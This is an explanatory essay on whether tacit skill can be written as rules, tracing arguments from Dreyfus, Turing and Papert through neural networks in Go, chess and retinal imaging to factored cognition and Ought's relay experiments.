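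Difficulties arose when builders wanted their systems to handle more cases. XCON grew to thousands of rules, and engineers had to keep rewriting a large share of them as the products changed. Specialists would agree to a rule, then add exceptions when they saw cases it got wrong, with no obvious end to the process. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who studied how people acquire skills, explained this by arguing that beginners follow rules, but experts stop using them and respond to the whole situation. When an interviewer asks for rules, they argued, experts can only go back to the ones they learned as students.

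The programs also lacked common sense. The AI pioneer John McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that MYCIN would prescribe two weeks of an antibiotic for a patient with cholera. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of the disease long before the two weeks were up. MYCIN had no rule about this because it had no information that patients could die.

Researchers had hoped to supply such background knowledge as a very large collection of facts and rules. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), write that when people tried this for everyday physics, such as how liquids and solids behave, either applying the rules required further common sense, or the formulas became too complicated for a child to plausibly have in mind. They suggest that a child who plays with water and blocks for several years learns to recognise typical cases and what to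 do about each, rather than a theory. On this view, know-how is "knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases".

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) said that his book now described a period that was over, rather than taking a controversial position in a continuing debate. He was largely right about AI built from hand-written rules and facts. That approach may have failed because the rules did not exist, or because interviews were a bad way to find them. Lewis Goldberg's formulas support the second explanation, at least for simple judgements. They are rules for a skilled judgement that the clinicians had not stated, and Goldberg found them without asking the clinicians how they reached a decision. The formulas used only test scores, so they provide little evidence about common sense.

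If know-how is a vast number of special cases, as has been suggested, no interviewer will ever collect them all, but a machine might still learn them from examples.

People still infer that we cannot build what we cannot describe. In *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), Schuering and Schmid review Dreyfus's arguments in light of newer AI and ask whether developers could create a machine with human creativity. They answer that we can't put into words how to achieve this "and hence cannot create the systems needed." That would follow only if developers had to describe a skill before a machine could acquire it.

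### Turing's reply

Alan Turing (1950) answered an early version of the argument, which he called "the argument from informality of behaviour", in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In his example, drivers follow a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, until a fault makes both appear together. Stopping is probably safest, but that decision may cause further difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules to cover every eventuality, even for traffic lights.

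He did not agree that people therefore cannot be machines. In his reconstruction of the argument, a man with a complete set of rules for his conduct would be no better than a machine, but there are no such rules, so men are not machines. This is like arguing that every dog is an animal and a cat is not a dog, so a cat is not an animal.

Turing thought the argument was tempting because people confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. *Rules of conduct* are instructions a person can be aware of and act on, such as "stop if you see red lights". *Laws of behaviour* are laws of nature that apply to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". If there were no complete laws of behaviour, people would not be machines. But the absence of rules of conduct does not show that there are no such laws, and we could never be sure we had searched enough for them.

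Turing described a program he had written for the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for a number they had not tried. Everything the machine did followed from a short list of instructions, but an observer who saw only its behaviour would probably never work out the instructions.

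Dreyfus accepted this reply to the claim that missing rules of conduct prove missing laws of behaviour. But he asked why the sceptic should have to prove that the laws are absent, and he thought "laws of behaviour" was ambiguous. If behaviour means the physical movements of a body, it surely obeys laws. Dreyfus granted that a digital computer could in principle reproduce the workings of the nervous system by solving the equations of its physics and chemistry. But if behaviour means meaningful action, such as understanding a sentence, physics gives no reason to think that a program could produce it by applying rules to facts about the world. A computer simulating the brain's chemistry would be processing information about chemicals, not the information the person is processing.

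Dreyfus is right that Turing had not shown that useful laws exist. Turing himself said he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. But Dreyfus concedes that a computer could in principle reproduce everything the nervous system does. If so, intuition is not beyond computation, which contradicts the sceptic's conclusion that machines cannot have it, and the dispute is about what is practical.

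Dreyfus argued that simulating the brain might be physically impossible, citing the physicist Hans Bremermann's calculation that no system can process more than about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. But that limit is too high to support his argument. If a simulation updated each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections a million times a second, and each update took a million bits of processing, it would need 10²⁶ bits per second. Bremermann's limit for one gram of matter is more than a billion trillion times that. The limit does rule out some kinds of brute force, such as examining every line of play in chess, but a simulated brain would not have to play that way. If each turn offers about 30 moves, a computer as heavy as the Earth, running for a billion years, could not examine every line much beyond 60 turns.

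There are also many options between simulating chemistry and writing rules about sentences. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks called perceptrons in the 1950s, wanted to use one of them. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, he thought it was easier to specify a physical system formally and study what it does than to specify intelligent behaviour formally and design a system to produce it. Dreyfus accepted in 1972 that a neural network might conceivably recognise melodies. A digital computer running such a network calculates the activity of simulated units and has no rules about melodies. Whether it recognises a tune doesn't depend on whether it processes the same information as a listener.

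### Papert and the sealed computer

The fiercest reply to Dreyfus came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician who helped lead AI research at MIT, where Dreyfus also taught. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft memo about Dreyfus's earlier papers, Papert (1968) accused him of the "unthinkable fallacy" of declaring a procedure impossible because one cannot think how to carry it out.

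Dreyfus had argued, for example, that a computer could not cope with words whose meaning depends on context, because the context is made up of other words and the machine would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert answered with a pair of equations, *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, so by Dreyfus's reasoning nobody could solve them, yet schoolchildren can find the answer, 100 and 1. Papert said that calculations with many mutually dependent variables raised deep mathematical problems, and that a philosopher's difficulty in imagining a solution was no guide to them. He did not claim that language was as easy as his example.

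He also imagined a sealed computer that sorts cubes into two stacks. Observers without its program try to work out its criterion. They easily find rough descriptions, but they may never discover exactly how it identifies a cube or chooses a stack. They might conclude that no program could simulate a computer. Even if they saw the program, they might be disappointed, because its instructions move numbers about and include nothing like "if six edges are visible".

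This is a better example than Turing's because people understand the task of sorting cubes. It shows that a skill can have an exact recipe at one level but no exact rule in the terms we would naturally use to describe it.

Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert enjoyed reporting that he had arranged for Dreyfus to play Richard Greenblatt's MIT chess program, and that Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing programs of the time, not predicting. The game didn't refute his views on common sense, which turned out to be much harder to program than chess.

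Papert committed the fallacy himself. In 1969 he and Marvin Minsky published a mathematical critique of Rosenblatt's perceptrons, proving that single-layer networks could not do certain tasks without becoming absurdly large. They had no such proof for networks with more layers, but they reported an "intuitive judgment" that the extension was "sterile", although they called confirming or rejecting this judgment an important research problem. Nearly all of today's neural networks have many layers.

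### Rules that are only approximately true

In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed an account of intuition that agrees with most of what Dreyfus said about rules. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, he suggested that people use one kind of processing when they consciously follow instructions and another for perception, practised skill and intuition. He modelled the intuitive kind as a network in which each unit's activity depends on that of many others. The network settles into a state that satisfies as many of its constraints as possible.

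In such a network, an everyday concept like coffee corresponds to a pattern across many units, and no single unit has to represent it. The pattern varies with context, since coffee is a hot liquid in a cup but a dry powder in a tin. A rule about coffee therefore has nothing fixed to refer to and can only approximate what the network does. The exact laws of the intuitive system are the equations for its units. Smolensky compared rules about concepts to Newton's mechanics, which works well for everyday objects but only approximates the quantum mechanics underneath.

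One of his examples was a small network that answered questions about an electrical circuit, such as what happens to the current when a resistance goes up. None of its units contained Ohm's law. When the network had a well-posed question and unlimited time, its answers obeyed the law perfectly. When the question was inconsistent or time was short, it still gave reasonable answers. Ohm's law described the network much as the equations of motion describe a planet, even though the network was a computer program.

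Dreyfus and Dreyfus found some support for this picture in a network that Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships. A few of its units corresponded roughly to features people use, such as generation or nationality, but most had no recognisable meaning. One could invent a name for the exact set of inputs that activates each unit, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus noted that teaching the network one more fact could change those sets, so the invented features would not add up to a theory of families.

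Smolensky therefore agrees with the sceptic that intuition has no exact rules in the expert's own terms, but rejects the conclusion that no machine could have it. His account was a hypothesis, and small networks like the one for circuits could not show that larger ones would match a human expert. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought neural networks deserved a chance, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had human needs and a humanlike body.

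### Does continuous coupling put a skill beyond rules?

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, March 2026) revives the stronger claim that tacit skill *cannot* be written as rules. Cheng uses the story of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi* who carves oxen with effortless skill. His best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used, which depends on the previous wrist angle. Cheng calls this continuous coupling, meaning that every variable changes smoothly with all the others.

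The sociologist Harry Collins argued that the physics of cycling is fully explicable but that people can't calculate fast enough to use it. Cheng disagrees with this kind of explanation. Cheng thinks the obstacle is the structure of the conditions rather than their number, because separate if-then rules cannot capture variables that define one another continuously.

The bicycle formula is a counterexample, because it relates speed, lean and curvature in a single line even though all three vary smoothly. Mutual dependence doesn't prevent calculation either. Each planet pulls on all the others, and astronomers predict their orbits by moving every planet forward a small step, recalculating all the pulls, and repeating. Cheng counts mathematical formulas among the discrete tools that lose information about continuous things. This step-by-step method is indeed inexact, but astronomers can often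 make the error as small as the task requires.

A set of if-then rules could approximate the butcher's skill. Cheng lists seven variables, including blade wear and the direction of the muscle fibres. Dividing each into 100 levels gives 100⁷, or 100 trillion, combinations, and one rule for each would make a fairly fine approximation. Nobody could write so many rules by hand, but that obstacle is sheer quantity, which Cheng rejects as the explanation for why nobody can state the recipe.

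Turing had dealt with a similar objection, that a digital machine could not imitate a continuous nervous system. His example was the differential analyser, a mechanical calculator that worked with continuous quantities and gave slightly inaccurate answers. If a questioner asked for the value of π, a digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer. But it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and the questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, an imitator of Cook Ding would need to carve as well as he does, but would not have to repeat his exact movements.

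Cheng also offers a proof by contradiction. If human-readable rules could fully describe a language model, they would amount to an expert system, but expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such rules exist. However, the evidence that expert systems are weaker comes from the ones that people managed to build. Rules that fully described a language model would, by definition, be an expert system as capable as the model. Nobody wrote such a system by interviewing experts, but that doesn't show that none is possible.

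In one sense, the rules for a language model are also already written down. Its weights are a long list of numbers in a file, and a much shorter program specifies how to multiply and add them. The weights are discrete on a digital computer, and engineers often store each one in 16 bits, which allows only 65,536 different values. The file and program together are a recipe, because a person could carry out every step by hand without using judgement. A model with 100 billion weights needs about two operations per weight for each word, so at one operation a second this would take more than 6,000 years per word.

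Only the part of Cheng's claim about human-readable rules holds up. Cheng cites a theorem that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs, so a short, exact account of a large network may not exist. Polanyi would then still be right about what people can tell each other. Copying a file of weights gives another computer the same skill at once, but an apprentice butcher would learn nothing about carving an ox from reading the file.

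## How can a machine learn a skill nobody can write down?

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps. The procedure is the same for two weights as for billions, but with two a reader can follow it by hand.

### One step of learning

Imagine a program that estimates the chance that a newborn baby has an infection from just two observations. The input *x*₁ is 1 if the baby's breathing has paused and 0 if it has not, and *x*₂ rates how pale the baby looks, from 0 to 1. A logistic model, one of the simplest learning programs, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability *p*:

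*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Both weights start at zero. The first baby has inputs (1, 0.5), and a blood test later confirms an infection, so the correct answer is 1. With zero weights, *z* is 0 and *p* is 0.50, which is no better than tossing a coin. The procedure then changes each weight by this rule:

new weight = old weight + *η* × (correct answer − *p*) × input

This is the general training formula applied to a logistic model, with the usual measure of error (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer). If the step size *η* is 1, *w*₁ becomes 0 + 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and *w*₂ becomes 0 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the same baby, *z* is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, and the prediction rises from 0.50 to about 0.65.

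Now suppose a second baby has inputs (0, 1) and turns out to be healthy. The model gives this baby a 0.56 chance of infection, which is too high, so the procedure lowers *w*₂ to about −0.31. It doesn't change *w*₁, because that input was 0. Lowering *w*₂ also reduces the first baby's predicted chance of infection, from 0.65 to 0.59. Because each example can partly undo what the model learned from another, engineers use many examples and usually much smaller steps, adjusting the weights until they give reasonably good predictions for all the examples.

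Nobody specified how much weight this program should give a pause in breathing. But people did choose the two observations, and a weighted sum can express only simple relationships between them. Suppose infection were likely when exactly one of the signs was present, and unlikely with both or neither. No choice of weights could capture this, because each sign alone would have to raise the total above some threshold, and both together would then raise it further.

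An extra layer solves the problem. One unit in it can switch on when at least one sign is present, and another only when both are. The output then subtracts the second unit from the first, which gives 1 for exactly one sign and 0 otherwise. Training can find these units, so engineers do not have to design them. Backpropagation works backwards from the error to calculate how much a small change to each earlier weight would have changed the error. It multiplies the effects along each path from that weight to the output, then adds the results.

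In a deep network, which has many layers, units can combine what earlier units have detected, so the inputs can be raw pixels or the squares of a board. Engineers need examples and a way to score the network's answers, rather than the specialist whom builders of expert systems needed to name the relevant signs.

### Judging a position in Go and chess

The board game Go was a good test of this method. Players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. Strong players can often see who is ahead, but programmers had never managed to write a good rule for judging this. A program can't make up for the missing rule by examining every continuation, because a typical turn has about 250 legal moves.

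*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), by David Silver and colleagues, describes DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. The *policy network*, which had 13 layers, gave every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves strong human players had made in about 30 million positions from their games. It predicted correctly in 57 per cent of new positions, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier program. It then improved by reinforcement learning, playing against earlier versions of itself. The resulting network chose its moves without looking ahead and won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 continuations before each move.

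The *value network* estimated the chance of winning from a position. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised their results and did badly on new games, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result. DeepMind avoided this problem by having the program play 30 million games against itself and training the network on one position from each.

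AlphaGo combined both networks with a search through possible continuations. The policy network narrowed down the moves to consider, and the value network helped judge the positions they led to. Klein's fire commanders worked in a similar way, though they rarely considered more than one plan. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. In its second game against Lee, it played a move that commentators at first took for a mistake. According to DeepMind, the policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. Imitating human intuition would not have led AlphaGo to that move, so the search and the value network must have contributed a lot to the choice.

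In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, the strongest chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the design that most language models use, with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the highest-scoring one.

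The network reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast chess against humans on Lichess. It also got every move right in 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. It could not have solved most of these from memory, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data.

The network's rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings earned against humans and against programs may not be comparable, and that the network's occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs. The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. It scored many moves as equally good and had no record of its earlier choices, so it could switch from one winning plan to another. In such positions Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves, so the games were not entirely free of search.

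A network that works "without search" may still do something like calculation internally. In smaller versions with equal numbers of weights, puzzle accuracy was 55 per cent with 2 layers and 81 per cent with 16, though it did not rise steadily in between and 32 layers brought no further gain. A deeper network can carry out more operations in sequence, some of which may amount to looking ahead.

The network trained on Stockfish learned to approximate in one pass what Stockfish works out by searching. Since Stockfish is a program, a sceptic could object that this skill was written down. That objection applies less to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela's value network scored 2418 without search, compared with 2299 for the network trained on Stockfish. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level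 Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer Leela network also plays at grandmaster level without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes another that can recognise a fortress, which is the sort of thing a human master sees immediately. In a fortress, the weaker side can hold out for a draw because the stronger side cannot break through.

Search still helps a great deal. In the same tournament, Leela scored 2858 when it could simulate 400 continuations per move. That is 440 points higher than the version without search, which means the version with search should take about 93 per cent of the points in a match between the two.

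### Reading a patient's sex from the retina

In Go and chess, human experts already had the skill. But Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network to tell whether a patient was a man or a woman from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors had no way to do this, so there was no expert to interview, and nobody could have written the rules for an expert system.

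*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017) describes a neural network trained on photographs from 284,335 patients. The correct answers came from patients' records, so nobody had to be able to work them out from the photographs. In the test on patients from UK Biobank, a British health study, the network's estimates of age were off by 3.26 years on average, less than half the error of a simple baseline.

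The network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, according to the review *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*. This means that, given randomly chosen photographs of one man and one woman, it would correctly tell which was which 97 per cent of the time. It was much weaker at telling smokers from non-smokers (0.71). It scored 0.70 at predicting heart attacks and similar events, about the same as a standard risk calculator that doctors already used.

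A network can be right for a reason that has nothing to do with the task. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Céline Budding (2025) describes a network that recognised horses by a watermark, because every photograph of a horse in its training set carried one. The retinal network could in principle have learned a similarly irrelevant cue. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports that the approach worked about equally well on photographs of Asian patients, which makes it less likely that the result depended on a quirk of one collection of photographs.

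Poplin's team also mapped the parts of each photograph that most influenced the network. When it predicted a person's sex, these were the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels and the macula at the centre of vision. A doctor can learn from these maps where to look, but not which features there distinguish men from women.

### Teaching a machine's skill to grandmasters

Sometimes people can get more than a location out of a network. In *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess ideas that AlphaZero had and humans lacked. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it had no human games to copy.

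When AlphaZero processes a position, the activity of the units in one of its layers forms a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers compared continuations that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that it had also considered. They looked for a second list of numbers, *v*, that would separate the two at every step:

*v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(worse)

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. They treated each *v* with few nonzero entries as a candidate concept and collected positions in which it was especially strong. Most candidates were of no use. They kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that a weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves after training on the example positions, and new, meaning that it described AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

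Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. They first solved some positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in them, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. With so few participants, some of the improvement may have come from practice or from new positions that happened to be easier.

The grandmasters learned from examples, not from a stated rule. Schut and colleagues therefore showed that people can isolate part of a machine's unstated skill and pass it on, but they put much less of it into words than was possible with the neonatal nurses' skill, which became a list of cues that a beginner could read. They could write down each *v* exactly, but a list of numbers would mean nothing to a chess player, so the concepts became something more like a well-chosen set of exercises.

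### Was deliberate reasoning the hard part?

By 2017, successes like AlphaGo had led Sarah Constantin, who posts as srconstantin, to guess that neural networks were already doing the part that people find effortless. They were best at recognising patterns and learning movements, which people do without trying once they have the skill. She suggested that deliberate thinking was "the hard part", and that people were wrong to assume it was easy just because it seems more orderly. She drew partly on the work of Dreyfus, but he had thought that computers would struggle with the skills people exercise without thinking, even though they could follow explicit rules.

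She also thought awareness might matter. Some people with damage to the brain's visual areas can guess where an object is while sincerely saying they see nothing, a condition called blindsight. Constantin was fairly sure the machine learning systems of the time always worked like that, without awareness. In people, awareness seems necessary for effortful attention, which is usually part of systematic thought, so she doubted that systems without awareness would be much good at reasoning. She labelled the post speculative and said she was not predicting what machines could never do.

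Reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering, have since weakened the second half of her guess. Engineers might reward a correct final answer to a mathematical problem, or a program that passes its tests. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its first such model, o1, solved 74 per cent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition with one attempt at each, compared with 12 per cent for its earlier model GPT-4o. Nobody has shown that these models are aware in Constantin's sense, so either this much reasoning doesn't require awareness or they have something that serves the same function.

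She was right about the order in which things happened, since networks matched people at recognising images and judging Go positions years before they could work through hard mathematics. But skills that people find effortless are not always easier for machines. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, a study of language models and chess, reported in April 2026 that its authors knew of no language model that played at competition level by reasoning in words. It named OpenAI's o3 as the best reasoning model at the game. Ruoss's much smaller network plays far better without reasoning in words, because it trained on billions of chess judgements. A system's training seems to matter more than whether people find the task effortful.

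### A model built for quick judgement

In *Bongard* (September 2026), Ding, Jin and Ji describe a model that their company, AgentBull, trained for what they call machine intuition, which they define as the ability to learn relationships within situations and use them to form direct judgements. A user describes a situation, asks a question and lists possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer without writing a chain of thought. This takes about 36 milliseconds for short requests.

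Training had three stages. The model first learned from 27 million judgements with known or estimated answers. It then practised on different versions of the same material, such as a question and its rewording, so that equivalent inputs would produce similar internal patterns. Finally it learned from the consequences of actions in 29 simulated environments, including games and business simulations. There Ding and colleagues scored its predictions in a way that rewards honest uncertainty. Suppose an action succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the model predicts success with probability *q*. Its average penalty is

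−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

which is smallest when *q* is 0.7. If the training had rewarded only naming the right outcome, the model would have done best by always backing success, and it could have become as overconfident as Kahneman was about his officer candidates.

On DecisionBench, a public test with 23,900 questions, the model got 78 per cent right and came fourth of 61 systems. On a separate set of simulated situations, its accuracy rose from 51 to 65 per cent during the last stage. The model was much weaker at games that require looking ahead. In Othello it won 24 of 32 games against a program that grabbed whatever it could, but only 4 of 32 against one that looked two moves ahead. Even then, the game software had worked out facts about each legal move for it, and it had been given a sentence stating what strategy to follow.

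Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test how well their model judges consequences in unfamiliar environments, and that it tends to accept wrong solutions when asked to check them. They evaluated the model themselves and compared it with other programs, not with people. The model also always chooses from answers that someone else has supplied. This is like accepting that *sky* fits before *dive*, *light* and *rocket* when someone suggests it, which is much easier than thinking of the word unaided.

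One of their results also shows that a correct answer may reveal little about what a model has learned. After the first stage, the model answered only 45 per cent of a set of questions correctly when they were turned into their logical opposites. By contrast, a person who knows that a contract has expired can also say whether it is still in force. The second stage raised the figure to 71 per cent, so the model still got 29 per cent of the reversed questions wrong.

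### Tacit knowledge or matching performance?

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a test in 1990 for whether a system has tacit knowledge of a rule or just produces the right answers, and Budding applies it to language models. On Davies's account, a system has this knowledge only if something inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour. The rule need not be explicit, as MYCIN's were, but conforming to it isn't enough. A network that sorts cats from dogs conforms to "pointy ears mean cat", but it may conform equally well to "slit pupils mean cat", and its answers alone may not show which it uses, if either.

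He set three conditions. *Semantic description* requires that the inputs and outputs mean something, as sentences do. *Causal systematicity* requires that a single internal mechanism handle all the cases that belong together. If a network answers "Paris" to many questions about the Eiffel Tower, the same part of it should produce the answer each time, rather than the network using a separate memorised response for each wording. *Syntactic structure* requires that the inputs that belong together share a property that activates this mechanism.

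Davies thought that neural networks failed the last condition. As Smolensky had illustrated with coffee, the pattern for a concept changes with its context, so the inputs have no single property in common. Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models first turn each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough to send related inputs through the same mechanism. This is reasonable, since Davies required a shared property only to ensure a shared mechanism, but it means the models pass a weaker test than his.

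Her evidence for a shared mechanism is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They scrambled the model's internal activity until it no longer gave the Eiffel Tower's correct location, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. They edited weights in one of those parts so that the model would place the tower in Rome. The model then usually gave the new location for other wordings of the question, while its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. If it had memorised a separate response to each sentence, changing one response would not have changed its answers to the other wordings.

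Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to other wordings or altered unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) also found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the method may not find where a model stores a fact. These results weaken the claim that each fact has one neat mechanism, though the model still seems to do more than match sentences.

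Researchers can also test a network on cases unlike its training data, to look for more than matching performance. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a chess network that plays without search. The network kept choosing legal moves in very unusual positions and partly adapted to a form of chess with shuffled starting squares, though programs that search did better. These results make memorisation an unlikely explanation, but they don't identify what inside the network produces the moves.

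Davies and Polanyi also mean different things by "tacit". Davies calls knowledge tacit if the system does not store it as an explicit rule, while Polanyi calls it tacit if the knower can't fully put it into words. A language model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is isn't tacit in Polanyi's sense, because the model can easily state it. AlphaZero's chess concepts are closer to what Polanyi had in mind. To pass Davies's test, a concept would need its own mechanism inside the network, so that disabling that mechanism changed AlphaZero's play wherever the concept mattered and nowhere else.

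## Must hard thinking be cut into small steps before a machine can do it?

The chess and Go networks learned whole judgements from examples, without anyone first dividing those judgements into parts. Factored cognition instead breaks sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. The *Factored Cognition* page on the forum LessWrong connects the idea to iterated amplification, a training method that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed.

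Iterated amplification starts with a person who has, say, ten minutes to answer a question. Engineers train an AI system to imitate that person, then give the person several copies of the system as assistants. The person splits a harder question into parts, sends them to the assistants and combines their answers. The engineers train a second system to imitate this whole team, give the person copies of the new system, and repeat. If each person passes on two sub-questions, a hundred rounds would produce a system that approximates a tree of about 10³⁰ people, each working for ten minutes.

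Christiano wanted this for safety. Engineers can collect thousands of examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but hardly any of what a person does in ten years. He also hoped that a system built from imitations of people doing small jobs for one another would be easier to trust than one that engineers reward for results, however it gets them. But the method can match other methods only if hard thinking can be divided into small jobs, and Shah told the Ramanujan story as a reason to doubt that it can.

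### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested the idea on people, without machine learning. Its chief executive, Andreas Stuhlmüller, acknowledged that the early trials were small and relied on people who already knew the theory. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a larger trial, which ran from September to November 2018 with advice from Ought.

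The organisers recruited 103 programmers to work on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need both an idea and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes to make notes and write code, then handed both to the next player, who had never seen the problem. Players started 40 problems and solved four.

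The players spent 48 hours in all, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, so many problems got no more time than a single person might have taken. The players also spent much of that time reading. One player remembered opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and needing the full ten minutes to read them. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

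The longest chain had 41 players. They made a lot of progress, but nobody fixed one faulty line of code, which set the first digit of a number incorrectly. Finding the error would have required understanding both the problem and the program, and nobody had time for both. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person. They did not compare the two carefully, and players might have learned to divide the work better with practice.

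Ought (2020) then tried the easier task of checking an argument rather than finding a solution. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert backed the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against them. Each judge then saw a single step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. An argument passed only if the judges accepted every step.

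Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 such arguments. The combined verdicts were right for 69 per cent of the arguments with sub-claims, compared with 55 per cent when judges saw only the claim. With sub-claims, the judges accepted one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. True claims are likely to be rejected when every step has to pass. The arguments had about four steps each, and if judges accept a sound step nine times out of ten, a sound four-step argument passes only 66 per cent of the time.

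These figures overstate the method's performance, because Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data. Three other settings gave 55, 59 and 67 per cent. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and in the supporting quotations Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats". A reader of the whole review would have realised that he meant immature adults, since he mentioned, for example, that one was a college graduate. But the evidence was scattered across the review, and no short quotation could counter the misleading ones. In another review, a whole paragraph showed that Ebert admired the film, though he didn't say so in any single sentence of it. Ought hoped to handle such cases with larger arguments.

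### Thoughts that awareness cannot divide

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, argued that even ordinary reasoning rests on steps that nobody can take apart. When someone is asked for 5 × 8, 40 simply comes to mind. For 12 × 17, most people need a few steps: 10 × 17 is 170, 2 × 17 is 34, and the sum is 204. Each of these results also just comes to mind, and so does the idea of splitting 12 into 10 and 2.

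Harth calls these units *primitives*, because people cannot consciously divide them any further. On this view, people use the word "intuition" when a primitive gives them an answer that they can't justify afterwards, and intuition is not a special way of thinking. They don't use the word for 5 × 8, because they could always justify the answer by counting. Ramanujan differed from other people in having much larger primitives.

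Primitives usually come from long experience, which creates a problem for factored cognition. A worker with ten minutes can't build a new one or receive one from a colleague in a written message. The designers could start with an expert who already has a good stock of primitives, but then the system couldn't add much to that stock.

Harth thought that dividing a problem well was itself a skill that grows as one works on the problem. He modelled this as compound growth. If each answered question adds a fraction *c* to what a person understands, then *t* questions multiply their understanding by

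(1 + *c*)ᵗ

Suppose someone with an hour asks excellent assistants 50 questions, and each answer increases their understanding by 10 per cent. Their understanding grows about 117-fold. Someone who works alone for years might gain only 0.1 per cent from each question but get through 10,000 of them, and their understanding would grow about 22,000-fold. The person with an hour could ask the assistants which question to ask next, but Harth suspected that finding the best questions was about as hard as solving the problem. His evidence that understanding compounds was a handful of everyday examples, so the model makes his worry precise but doesn't show that it is true.

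He gave an 85 per cent chance that Ought would not get people who didn't know a subject to solve the hardest exercise in that subject's textbook if each person worked for at most 30 minutes. He was more hopeful about debate, a related method in which AI systems propose how to divide the problem and a human judge checks a single disputed step, so the judge does not have to find the proof.

Shah did not expect a small group to solve hard textbook exercises either. But he pointed out that a tree of 10³⁰ workers need not reason as one person does. It could try far more approaches than any individual would have time for. This is a reasonable answer to Harth, though it also means no experiment with a hundred volunteers could show that the method fails.

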